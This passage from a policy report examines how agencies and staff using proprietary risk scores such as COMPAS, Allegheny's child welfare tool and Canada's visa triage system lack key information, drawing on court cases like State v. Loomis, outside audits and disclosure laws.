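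### What a probation officer can learn from the COMPAS guide

In the guide, Northpointe explains that its violence score combines five things: a person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and record of breaking supervision rules. It then prints the formula without the numbers:

*violence score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × work and education problems + w × noncompliance*

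A probation officer can see from this which way each factor moves the score, but not how far. An example helps a little by showing that age can outweigh a long violent record, which few people would guess. In it, a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violence or weapons offenses, first arrested at 33, gets a violence score of only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. But Northpointe also makes a mistake in the example, giving the man a medium score for work and education problems, then writing that he has no such problems and that this lowers his risk.

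The guide is better on what the score omits. It explains that the violence score leaves out the current offense because, in Northpointe's research, it did not help to predict violence in general. An officer writing a report on someone just arrested for a violent robbery therefore learns that the robbery is not in the score, and why. Northpointe adds that the type of crime might still justify overriding the recommended level of supervision, based on policy or professional experience. For domestic and sexual assault, where the current offense does help to predict reoffending, it recommends separate tools. Explaining the omission is more useful than only listing missing features, since a model may leave out a fact because it does not improve the prediction.

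Northpointe also expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases and encourages them to override it, with a recorded reason. It cites no study for this figure, but a supervisor could still use it to reassure staff who fear that any override will count against them.

The guide is more confusing about the general reoffending score. Drug involvement is one of the score's main inputs, but the same passage describes risk scores as based mostly on fixed facts about the past, and adds that current needs such as substance abuse can strongly affect the chance of reoffending. An officer could reasonably conclude that the score leaves out a client's drug problem and raise the estimate because of it, counting the problem twice.

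Even the formula printed in the guide may be wrong. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that data from Florida do not fit it. The formula lowers the score by the same amount for five more years of age at 20 as at 50, but the effect of age in the data seems to change over a person's life. Two Northpointe representatives replied that the formula is an informal description for practitioners and that the guide is not a technical document, and Rudin and colleagues objected that the formula is an equation.

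Northpointe is partly right, because practitioners don't need the exact curve, but they do need to know roughly when age matters. If most of the fall in risk comes in a person's twenties, a probation officer who trusts the formula will misjudge how much a client's age has already affected the score. One sentence in the guide would have prevented this without revealing any of the weights.

The company also maintains that every agency using its tools already has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. If that is true, agencies could tell their probation officers some of what they don't know about COMPAS. But in Wisconsin, the reports that judges receive carry a warning that the tool's proprietary nature has been invoked to prevent disclosure of how it weighs factors.

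### Accuracy figures that staff cannot use

On error rates, the COMPAS guide gives a table of AUCs from seven studies, ranging from 0.65 to 0.74. Northpointe describes values from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. The table does not show what share of people at each score reoffended, which is the figure a user could apply to a client.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services makes the same choice in a more misleading form. Under the question "How accurate is the AFST?", it gives 70 percent, "if measured by area under the curve", and adds that the new model is better than digital mammography in women without symptoms. An AUC measures only how well the model ranks children by risk, but a screener might take the figure to mean that 70 of every 100 scores are right. In a footnote, the county discloses that it had earlier published a higher figure, inflated by the way the developers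 had split the data. The county deserves credit for the correction, but a screener who had learned the old figure in training would have had to find the footnote to know it was wrong.

The same document has more useful numbers elsewhere. Half of the children the model scored as highest risk entered foster care within two years if the county investigated. Of the lowest-risk referrals it investigated, 1 percent led to a placement. The researchers also compared scores with hospital records. Children who scored 20 were 21 times as likely as children who scored 1 to go to the hospital for a self-inflicted injury or suicide attempt. Both rates were low, at 0.65 percent and 0.03 percent, so more than 99 of every 100 children with the highest score had no such visit.

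New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) has published rearrest rates by risk level, which the COMPAS guide's table lacks. In its study of people on probation, 16.9 percent of those COMPAS rated low risk were arrested again, compared with 32.7 percent of those rated medium and 53.8 percent of those rated high. So about 46 of every 100 people rated high risk had no new arrest. An agency can calculate such rates from scores and arrest records without knowing any of the model's weights.

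The New York study also reports an AUC of 0.71, and a short calculation shows why that figure can't replace the rates. The AUC depends on how scores are spread among people who reoffend and among people who do not. It does not depend on how many people are in each group. Suppose another state has the same spread of scores in both groups, and so the same AUC, but the odds of rearrest there are half as high. In New York, the odds for a person rated high risk are 53.8 to 46.2, or about 1.16. Halving them gives 0.58, and the chance of rearrest becomes

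*0.58 / (1 + 0.58) ≈ 37 percent.*

A judge in that state who relied on New York's figure would overestimate the risk by 17 points, and the AUC would not show the error. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) criticizes developers of high-impact risk tools for defending their models with the AUC, which does not account for the choice of threshold. A court that detains only people above a certain score needs to know how often the model is wrong about them.

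### What Canada's visa officers know

IRCC has used its sorting system since 2018, at first for applications from China and India. The system separates routine applications from complex ones and can decide on its own that a routine applicant is eligible for a visa. An officer then checks for security and criminal problems and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system never refuses an application or recommends refusing one, and makes the eligibility check for routine applications 87 percent faster.

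The officers who make these decisions are not told the rules that the system uses to sort applications or approve eligibility, or given any information about its analysis of the case. Das and colleagues found this in the impact assessment, so it is deliberate department policy. Other officers do know something about the rules. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, officers help create the rules for visitor visas, and IRCC has experts check that the rules reflect the law and good practice.

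Withholding the analysis is apparently meant to keep an officer's judgment independent, as it is for DWP's reviewers. This is sensible for complex applications, because the officer has to assess the whole file anyway and can't be swayed by an analysis they don't see. The case is weaker for routine applications, where the system has already settled eligibility. An officer may reopen that question if they find information that affects it. But if the file shows, for example, that the applicant recently lost a job, the officer can't tell whether the system took this into account, and so can't tell whether it is a reason to doubt the approval.

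IRCC checks the system by having officers fully review some of the applications the system would approve. This is a good safeguard, but in its account the department doesn't state what percentage is reviewed or how often officers disagree with the system.

The form's design accounts for some of what is missing. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. Most of the others are closed questions whose answers earn points, and the total determines an impact level from 1 to 4. The visa system received a 2, for moderate impact. Its assessment refers to bias tests, audit trails and logs of overrides, but repeatedly states that many of these are not public. It contains little about which features the system uses or what makes an application "complex". IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), another completed form, on work permits, lists the respondent as "Various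 Stakeholders at IRCC" and the job title as "N/A", so an officer with a question about an answer has no named person to contact.

The National Research Council's peer review is more informative. It explains how the developers trained and tested the model, and how they dealt with the small share of refusals in the data. It also praises the model, a decision tree, for its transparency. The reviewers suggested experimenting with more complex methods, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The department reported in its assessment that the process was not hard to explain, but it arranged for the officers who handle the applications to get no explanation.

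Applicants know even less. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit, roughly 5 percent of which concerned visitor visas. Applicants compared bank balances, family ties and waiting times to try to work out what IRCC wanted. The posts are not a representative sample. Officers also make all the refusals, so many of the refusal letters that puzzled applicants may have had nothing to do with the model.

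### Records that agencies never had

Outsiders can request records that an agency has not published. Brauneis and Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) reported the results of 42 such requests in 23 American states. The requests concerned six predictive programs, including the Public Safety Assessment, Rapid Safety Feedback and the Allegheny tool. The two law professors wanted enough information to identify the policy choices in each program and to judge its usefulness and fairness. They almost never got it. The exception was Allegheny County, which provided the model's factors and weights and a detailed account of its development.

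Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies often had no records to disclose, either because nobody had created them or because a contractor had created them and never given them to the agency. This was a bigger obstacle than the sweeping claims of trade secrecy they also encountered.

Missing records can do more harm than a refusal to release existing ones. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, and a judge can order the agency to release all or part of a document, but not a validation study that nobody carried out. Missing records affect staff more directly, because managers who never received a description of the model cannot explain it in training, even if they want to.

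An agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can ask the vendor for a definition of the score, a list of the features and the results of past tests. Afterward it may have to pay extra or rely on the vendor's goodwill. In Illinois, a plain written definition might have prevented the confusion over what a Rapid Safety Feedback score meant. Brauneis and Goodman recommend that contractors tell agencies how they developed a model, and that agencies record what they want it to achieve, how they implemented it and how they tested it. Brauneis and Goodman think releasing the code is usually unnecessary.

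Northpointe's statement that its customers have full access to the scoring logic is consistent with these findings. An agency may know exactly how a vendor calculates a score and still have no record of why it chose the tool or how well the tool works on local people. Only the agency can explain its choice, and it is in the best position to provide evidence of how well the tool works locally.

### California's count of zero

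People can ask for documents about a model only if they know it exists. California's agencies report every year to the state technology department on their high-risk decision systems. The state reported none in 2025 and six in 2026. Johnson (2026) explains in *California admits using high-risk AI* that the six include systems the state had failed to report a year earlier. At least part of the increase therefore reflects better reporting rather than new technology.

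The count of zero should have been questioned at the time. The COMPAS guide cites a 2010 study of 25,009 people leaving California's prisons, so the state's corrections department had experience with risk scores long before the inventory began. The study does not show that the department was still using COMPAS in 2025. A department that has scored prisoners for years may also no longer think of the score as a "high-risk system", just as most staff in the Midwestern foster care agency did not recognize their form as an algorithm.

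Definitions can also exclude tools that influence decisions. IRCC stresses that Chinook, which condenses visa applications to speed up processing, is based on Excel and uses no artificial intelligence. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on its summaries without reviewing the full application. An inventory limited to AI would leave Chinook out, although officers who use it still need to know what its summaries omit.

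### What a complete document still leaves out

A document describes a model as it was on a certain date. The 2018 peer review of Canada's visa system endorses retraining the model every three months. If IRCC has kept to that schedule, it has retrained the model about 30 times since. The rules may have changed little, but the review can't show that. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the public entry that includes the review, warns that the review does not cover everything in the government's directive on automated decisions, which came into force a year after the review.

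Each COMPAS score ranks a person against a comparison group, which in the 2012 guide consisted of people assessed in 2004 and 2005. The company, equivant, has since issued a newer edition, the *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), and now also sells a revised tool, COMPAS-R, whose scoring it describes as "point-additive" and transparent. A probation officer who finds the 2012 guide online may be reading about a tool that their agency no longer uses.

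A manual for a product sold to many agencies also can't cover each agency's settings. Northpointe offered eight comparison groups, divided by sex and by whether people were in prison, in jail or on probation, and each agency chose its own. The same answers could score low in comparison with prisoners and higher in comparison with people on probation. Staff have to learn from their own agency which group it picked. An agency can provide this kind of information in its own manual. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) covers the risk scales, their validity and the department's policies on the reports in which they appear.

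General documentation also cannot show what happened in a particular case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services discloses that its model loses access to an unfounded report after one year and 120 days, when the law requires the report's deletion. It also discloses that a person may have two identities in the database, in which case the score may miss everything filed under one of them. A screener who has read this still doesn't know whether either has happened to the family on the screen. The screener should look for records missing because of a duplicate identity, which is an error, but the law's requirement that a report be deleted is a reason not to put it back into the decision from memory.

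Few of these documents were written for people who decide cases. The peer review is for specialists, and the British record is for the public. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) is an exception. It covers a COMPAS score for defendants awaiting trial and answers short questions, such as who created the score and what data it was trained on. The 2,831 people in the training data were felony defendants from a study in Kent County, Michigan, and most had been released under supervision. A judge in another state can tell from this that the score may not fit local defendants, or people released without supervision.

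Employees may not have time to read even a document of that kind. Northpointe put its software manuals under the Help tab on every client's site, where any user could find them. Douglas County trained its caseworkers in person, but some still had not read the materials. An agency could test whether its documentation works by asking staff a few questions about the score, such as whether it includes the current offense.

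## Court cases and outside audits of secret models

In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a judge could use a COMPAS score that nobody in the courtroom could explain, but it required a written warning. Other courts and outside auditors have since examined secret scores in more detail and found that agencies often knew as little about them as the staff using them.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its risk section is a bar chart with scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness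 of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, treated the calculation as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or arrived at the scores. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. A defense expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

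In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) explained why the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, so he could check those facts. He and the judge had the same copy, and he could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The justices accepted that considering Loomis's sex made the scores more accurate.

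The ruling lets judges use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision is safe. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together because a judge who concludes that a defendant can't be supervised safely has usually also decided on prison, and the score may inform only the first conclusion.

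### A warning with few facts in it

Every presentence report that includes COMPAS must list those limits. The court also required five cautions, but most omit the fact a judge would need to act on them.

| What the judge must be told | What the judge still needs to know |
|---|---|
| The vendor's property rights have prevented disclosure of how it weighs factors and determines scores | Which facts the score already counts |
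| Scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals | What share of the group reoffends |
| Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | How large the difference is |
| COMPAS uses a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating | Whether scores run too high or too low in Wisconsin |
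| The tool was developed for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Little, because the ruling lists the permitted uses |

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case argued that the cautions were unlikely to make judges meaningfully more skeptical, partly because they don't convey how strong the criticisms are. This seems mostly right. A judge who reads that some studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to discount a score of 8 slightly or ignore it.

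The court could have made the cautions more useful without revealing Northpointe's secrets. Bradley cites New York's validation study for its conclusion that COMPAS predicted reoffending satisfactorily, but a judge would have learned more from the study's rearrest rates by risk level. She also repeats an explanation from Wisconsin's corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offense on record. A judge could apply that to a defendant immediately, but the court left it out of the five cautions.

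The cautions also don't mention double counting, which the corrections department could have explained in one sentence. The sentencing judge said the high scores "reinforced" what Loomis's history and offense had already suggested. The Supreme Court treated this as evidence that COMPAS had made no difference, but it also noted that the risk scores are based largely on criminal history. A judge who has read that a defendant has 12 arrests and repeated failures on probation learns little from a high score calculated largely from those same facts.

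The court could have learned more about COMPAS than it did. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief about it, which Abrahamson called a mistake. The parties disagreed about whether COMPAS used sex as a risk factor or only to choose a comparison group. Northpointe's practitioner guide did show that the comparison groups were divided by sex.

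No published study appears to have measured whether the cautions changed sentences in Wisconsin. In the apartment-pricing experiments, a warning about something odd in a particular apartment helped people correct the model's error. But the Loomis cautions are the same for every defendant, and a judge who sees them every week may stop reading them. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. Their explanations would at least show whether they had understood the warning, but they would still need the missing facts.

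### Houston: a score the school district could not check

Houston's school district used a score from the software company SAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. The score compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average. SAS kept its code and methods secret from both the teachers and the district. The score measured past performance rather than risk, but the managers who acted on it had the same problem as staff who use secret risk models, because they could not see how it was calculated.

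In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the school district did not verify teachers' scores or pay anyone else to do so. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district also told teachers that if it found an error in one score, it would not recalculate that score alone, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results.

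Even the labels were easy to misread. SAS divided each teacher's estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty:

*index = estimated effect / standard error*

Teachers with an index below −2 received the lowest rating, "well below", which the district said meant their students fell "substantially short" of expected growth. But the index also depends on how certain the estimate is. In an invented example, one teacher's students fall 3 points short with a standard error of 1, for an index of −3. Another's fall 5 points short with a standard error of 3, for an index of about −1.7. The first teacher gets the worse rating, although the second has the larger estimated shortfall.

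Principals had reason to follow the scores anyway. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it evaluated principals on progress toward that goal. The teachers alleged that it also made supervisors change their classroom observation ratings to match the scores, which the district denied. Smith found a genuine dispute over the facts but did not send it to trial, because he ruled that the teachers' claim of unequal treatment would fail even if the district had done this. If the allegation was true, classroom observations could no longer serve as the main independent check on a wrong score.

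Smith ruled that the teachers could go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. He compared them with air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district could not then dismiss teachers over scores nobody could check. He rejected the teachers' other claims. The claim that the scores were irrational failed because the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise tools, so the ruling did not establish that the scores were inaccurate. The parties settled. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on the scores because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

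The Houston and Wisconsin rulings differ partly because the score seemed to matter more in Houston. Houston had written its scores into its dismissal policy, while the Wisconsin judge said COMPAS had made no difference. This gives officials a legal reason to play down a score's influence, so their statements that a score mattered little are weak evidence of how it was used.

### Arkansas: assessors who could not explain the cuts

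Until 2016, assessors in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state then adopted a formula that sorted people into levels of need, each with a set number of hours. Assessors still visited and asked questions, but the software decided the hours. There were 286 questions, according to a Guardian article reposted by the AI Incident Database. Colin Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 items affected the result.

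Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours although her condition had not improved. She told Lecher that neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand why. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who sued the state, said nurses blamed the computer. People in the program alleged in a state lawsuit that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

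Vendor secrecy does not fully explain this case. InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, designed the formula, which fits on about 20 printed pages, and licensed it to software companies. But De Liban did not learn that the state was using an algorithm until after he had sued. InterRAI's president, Brant Fries, told Lecher that the people putting the system into use were responsible for explaining it.

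In court, De Liban asked Fries to apply the formula to the assessment of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the state was using the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours. The software vendor, the Center for Information Management, had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. Fries estimated that this omission had hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries, but he considered it a defensible choice between two versions, not an error. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which it accepted was its mistake. That error produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

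An assessor who knew that diabetes was supposed to count might have questioned a diabetic client's result. Appeals were a poor substitute because people didn't know what to challenge. De Liban said that at one point only nine of 196 appeals had succeeded, most of them on procedural grounds. The state later began giving people lists of the assessment answers that had changed since the previous year. These lists also help assessors, because if a client's hours have fallen sharply but no relevant answers have changed, the cause is probably the formula or the software.

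Explaining the formula would not have restored assessors' discretion. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that after a state judge barred the formula in 2018 because the department had not given adequate public notice, the federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas it could not let nurses set the hours instead. The department brought the formula back under an emergency rule. The state Supreme Court later overturned a ruling that this was contempt of court, the newspaper reported.

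Idaho claimed that a care-funding formula it had built itself was a trade secret. Lecher reports that the formula cut some people's funds by as much as 42 percent. According to the ACLU's lawyer, the officials who heard appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. The lawsuit revealed that the state had thrown out most of its data as flawed and built the formula from the rest.

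Dow (2026), citing NBC News, writes that almost 900 disabled people in Nebraska have faced care cuts linked to an algorithm, and that families describe assessments full of mistakes.

### Why Illinois dropped Rapid Safety Feedback

Illinois abandoned its privately owned child welfare score because officials thought it didn't work, not because it was secret. The director of the state's child welfare department said it "didn't seem to be predicting much." According to Chicago Tribune findings quoted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), the tool gave more than 4,100 children a 90 percent or greater probability of death or serious injury within two years, including 369 at 100 percent. It did not give a high score to Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who was found dead after at least ten abuse investigations involving her home.

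If those percentages had been real probabilities, the state should have expected at least

*0.9 × 4,100 = 3,690*

of the children to be killed or severely injured within two years. A supervisor who knew roughly how many such cases the state had each year could have seen that the label was wrong. Eckerd Connects, the nonprofit behind the tool, pointed out that the 4,100 cases were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 it had analyzed. That makes the number of alerts seem more reasonable, but it does not make a 90 percent label accurate.

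The department's records were also faulty. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) describes data entry errors, missing information and rules that required the department to erase reports it had judged unfounded. A child with several such reports could therefore appear to have none. The Associated Press reported that the department planned to change how it linked investigations and was considering asking for a law that would let it keep unproven allegations.

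Eckerd said it had designed the scores for experienced professionals trained on the model, who would review cases with frontline staff. But in Illinois, the alerts went directly to untrained caseworkers, who were overwhelmed. The Chronicle of Social Change lists the alarming alerts, the missed deaths and the no-bid contract as apparent reasons for ending the program.

A year earlier, Morisy (2016) had asked the department for records that might have exposed some of these problems. The request, *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*, covered the software, the training materials and any validation studies. The department sent a letter and two redacted contracts.

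### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants. Courts can already protect trade secrets with protective orders, which limit who may see the disclosed information and how they may use it. Judges use these orders in lawsuits between businesses, where the person reading the secret may work for a direct competitor. A criminal defendant is much less likely to compete with the company. Wexler also argues that a privilege encourages companies to withhold more than they need to and puts their property above the defendant's liberty.

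One of Wexler's examples is Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board turned down after a COMPAS assessment that he said contained a wrong answer. He could identify the answer, but neither he nor the board could show how much it had affected his score, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. This is a weakness in the Loomis court's argument that a defendant can protect himself by checking the answers.

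Northpointe replies that its algorithms are a core part of its business and would lose their value if it released them. Other vendors add that outsiders can test a program without reading its code. Cybergenetics, which makes the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, took this position in a California murder case, and in 2015 an appeals court let it withhold its source code. The company has a point, since error rates come from testing, not from reading code. But tests on past cases can miss a fault that affects only a few people, and they can't show whether somebody entered the right answers for a particular defendant. Vendors can also fairly object that a protective order can't undo a leak.

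The dispute matters less for staff, who rarely need the exact weights that Wexler wants defense experts to examine. If a vendor insists that even the list of features is secret, an agency could have its employees sign a confidentiality agreement.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the European Union's Court of Justice, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because the explanation must be concise and understandable. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her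 personal data had been different.

If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the scored person's right to an explanation. National law can't require that the secret always win. The ruling concerns the rights of the person scored and gives none to the employee who uses the score. An employee could still learn from the explanation which recorded facts mattered, but not necessarily which relevant facts the model left out.

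### What each level of audit access can reveal

Audit access is what an outside examiner is allowed to see or do. Examiners usually learn more with more access, but with modest access they can still answer some of the questions that matter most to staff.

| Access | What an examiner can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Identify the target, the features and the tests the developer reports | Whether the software works as described |
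| Scores with outcomes | Calculate error rates for each score and group | Why a particular person's score is high |
| Freely chosen queries | Change one fact at a time and see how the score moves | Errors in the agency's records, and how the developer chose the data |
| Code, weights and training data | Reproduce scores, find coding errors and test other designs | How staff use the score |

In Arkansas, the software was using a different formula from the printed one, so the documents alone would have been misleading. Recalculating one person's result exposed the mistake. In Houston, the teachers' expert saw some of the code, but would also have needed the equations, decision rules and assumptions that SAS kept secret to reproduce the scores.

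An examiner who can choose the test cases can learn a lot about a simple model. If a score is a weighted sum of 20 features and the software returns the exact total, the examiner can calculate every weight from 21 well-chosen cases, one as a baseline and one for each feature. A vendor may refuse such access for this reason. Rounding the scores to a scale of 1 to 10 makes the weights much harder to recover, but an examiner can still find, for example, the age at which an otherwise identical person drops from a 6 to a 5.

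### ProPublica and the two meanings of a false alarm

The news organization ProPublica had no access to the COMPAS software. For *Machine Bias* (2016), its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. In the main analysis, they followed more than 7,000 people for two years and counted scores of 5 to 10 as medium or high risk.

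| Result after two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those rated medium or high, share with no new offense | 37% | 41% |
| Of those rated low, share with a new offense | 35% | 29% |
| Of those with no new offense, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new offense, share rated low | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasized the last two rows and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe emphasized the first row and replied that a medium or high rating meant about the same for both groups. Both sets of figures are correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how they are connected in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of those rated medium or high who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders rated low. The share of people with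 no new offense who nevertheless got a medium or high rating is

*p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).*

In the Broward data, about 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new offense. The formula gives

*Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 ≈ 45 percent*

*White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 ≈ 23 percent.*

When recorded reoffending differs this much between groups, an imperfect score can't equalize all of these rates at once. The records may reflect heavier policing of Black neighborhoods, and neither side's calculation corrects for that.

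The first two rows are closer to what a judge needs, since a judge knows the rating but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Judges may not sentence people on the basis of race, so they can't use the separate columns by race to adjust a particular defendant's risk. They could use the overall finding that about 39 of every 100 people rated medium or high had no new offense within two years. ProPublica also found that only 20 percent of the people the tool predicted would commit a violent crime did so. The racial differences matter more to the officials deciding whether to keep the tool and where to set its thresholds. Bradley's opinion reports ProPublica's conclusion about race and Northpointe's objection to it, but gives none of these rates.

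### An attempt to reconstruct COMPAS

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker used ProPublica's data to try to work out how COMPAS calculates its scores. They could not run invented cases through the software, so they looked for patterns in real people's scores. They reasoned that the people with the lowest scores at each age probably had almost nothing besides age raising their risk, so those scores should show the effect of age alone. They fitted a curve to the lowest scores, subtracted it from everyone's score and tried to explain the remainder with criminal history and other data.

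The curve for age differed from the straight line in Northpointe's guide. This finding also weakened part of ProPublica's argument, because ProPublica's statistical test for racial bias had not allowed for such a curve, and age and race are related in the data. Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct the model only partly because they lacked many of the answers from the COMPAS questionnaire. They could not tell whether an unexplained difference came from a missing answer or an unknown rule.

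They also found people with long criminal records and surprisingly low scores. They suspected data entry errors but could not confirm them without all the answers and the formula. This finding is the most likely to help with a case. A judge who sees a low violence score beside a long record of violence should have someone check the answers before relying on the score.

### An audit of the Allegheny tool

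Allegheny County allowed much closer examination of its child welfare tool, and the tool's developers had published its weights. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2023), by Marissa Gerchick, Tobi Jegede and colleagues, uses county data and documents to study how the developers' design choices affected families. Most of the researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union or the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which are both advocacy organizations. The researchers were therefore not neutral about the tool, but others can check their argument against the published method.

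The researchers examined the rule that gives a household the score of its highest-scoring child. This may suit a county that wants to avoid missing any child at risk, but one child's record can bring the whole family under suspicion. The researchers treat the rule as a policy decision that the developers made while building the model. If a screener takes a call about a baby and the high score belongs to a teenage sibling, the score is weaker evidence about the baby than it appears.

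Gerchick and colleagues also criticized features that record whether someone has ever been in the county jail or used certain public services. Such a fact stays in a family's score even if the family does well for ten years. A screener who knows this can look up the date in the file and consider what has happened since. The old record may still help predict removal, so its age is a reason to look more closely but not to dismiss the score.

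The researchers' broader concern was that these choices could increase racial disparities and disadvantage people with disabilities. The county has to address that by changing the model or its thresholds, since a screener can't correct a pattern across thousands of families one referral at a time. But the county could tell screeners which child's score they are looking at without disclosing anything about the model.

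## Laws and contracts that require disclosure to users

In Loomis, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ordered that judges who use the risk score receive a warning, but the warning contains few facts about the score. Most other disclosure rules require more detail, which goes to people other than the score's user.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply high-risk AI and organizations that use it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, and two White House memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22, apply to American federal agencies. An Idaho statute covers the scores that courts use before trial. American rules for health-record software do require disclosure to the user, a doctor or nurse, but the federal government is about to remove that requirement.

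| Rule | What it requires someone to disclose | Who must disclose it | Must it reach the person using the score? | If the vendor claims secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2, 2027 | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | The vendor, or an agency that builds its own model | It must reach the agency, which must train whoever oversees the system | The article on instructions has no exception for secrets, but does not require code or weights |
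| Canada's directive (2023 text) | A public impact assessment, and documentation and training for employees | The department | Yes, above the lowest impact level, but it does not specify which employees | The department must keep the right to test the software and have outsiders audit it |
| US M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Whatever the agency's disclosure terms cover | The agency and its vendor | The agency must train operators, but there is no fixed list of facts | The contract decides |
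| Idaho's pretrial law | Everything used to build and validate the tool, and the calculation of a defendant's score | The tool's builder and user | No, it goes to the public and the parties to the case | Secrecy can't block disclosure in a court case |
| US health-software rule, until about the end of 2026 | 31 facts about a predictive tool | The software developer | Yes, on the screen or through a link | Software need not flag facts that another company has left out |

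### Europe: instructions for the agency, training for the overseer

The AI Act's main requirements cover the "high-risk" uses listed in its third annex. These include estimating whether a person will reoffend or become a victim of crime, and deciding who gets essential public benefits and services. Catalonia's RisCanvi and Spain's VioGén appear to fit the first description, though a questionnaire with a fixed scoring formula may not count as AI under the Act. The annex does not name child protection.

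Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the information needed to interpret its output. An agency that builds its own model is also a provider and has the same duty.

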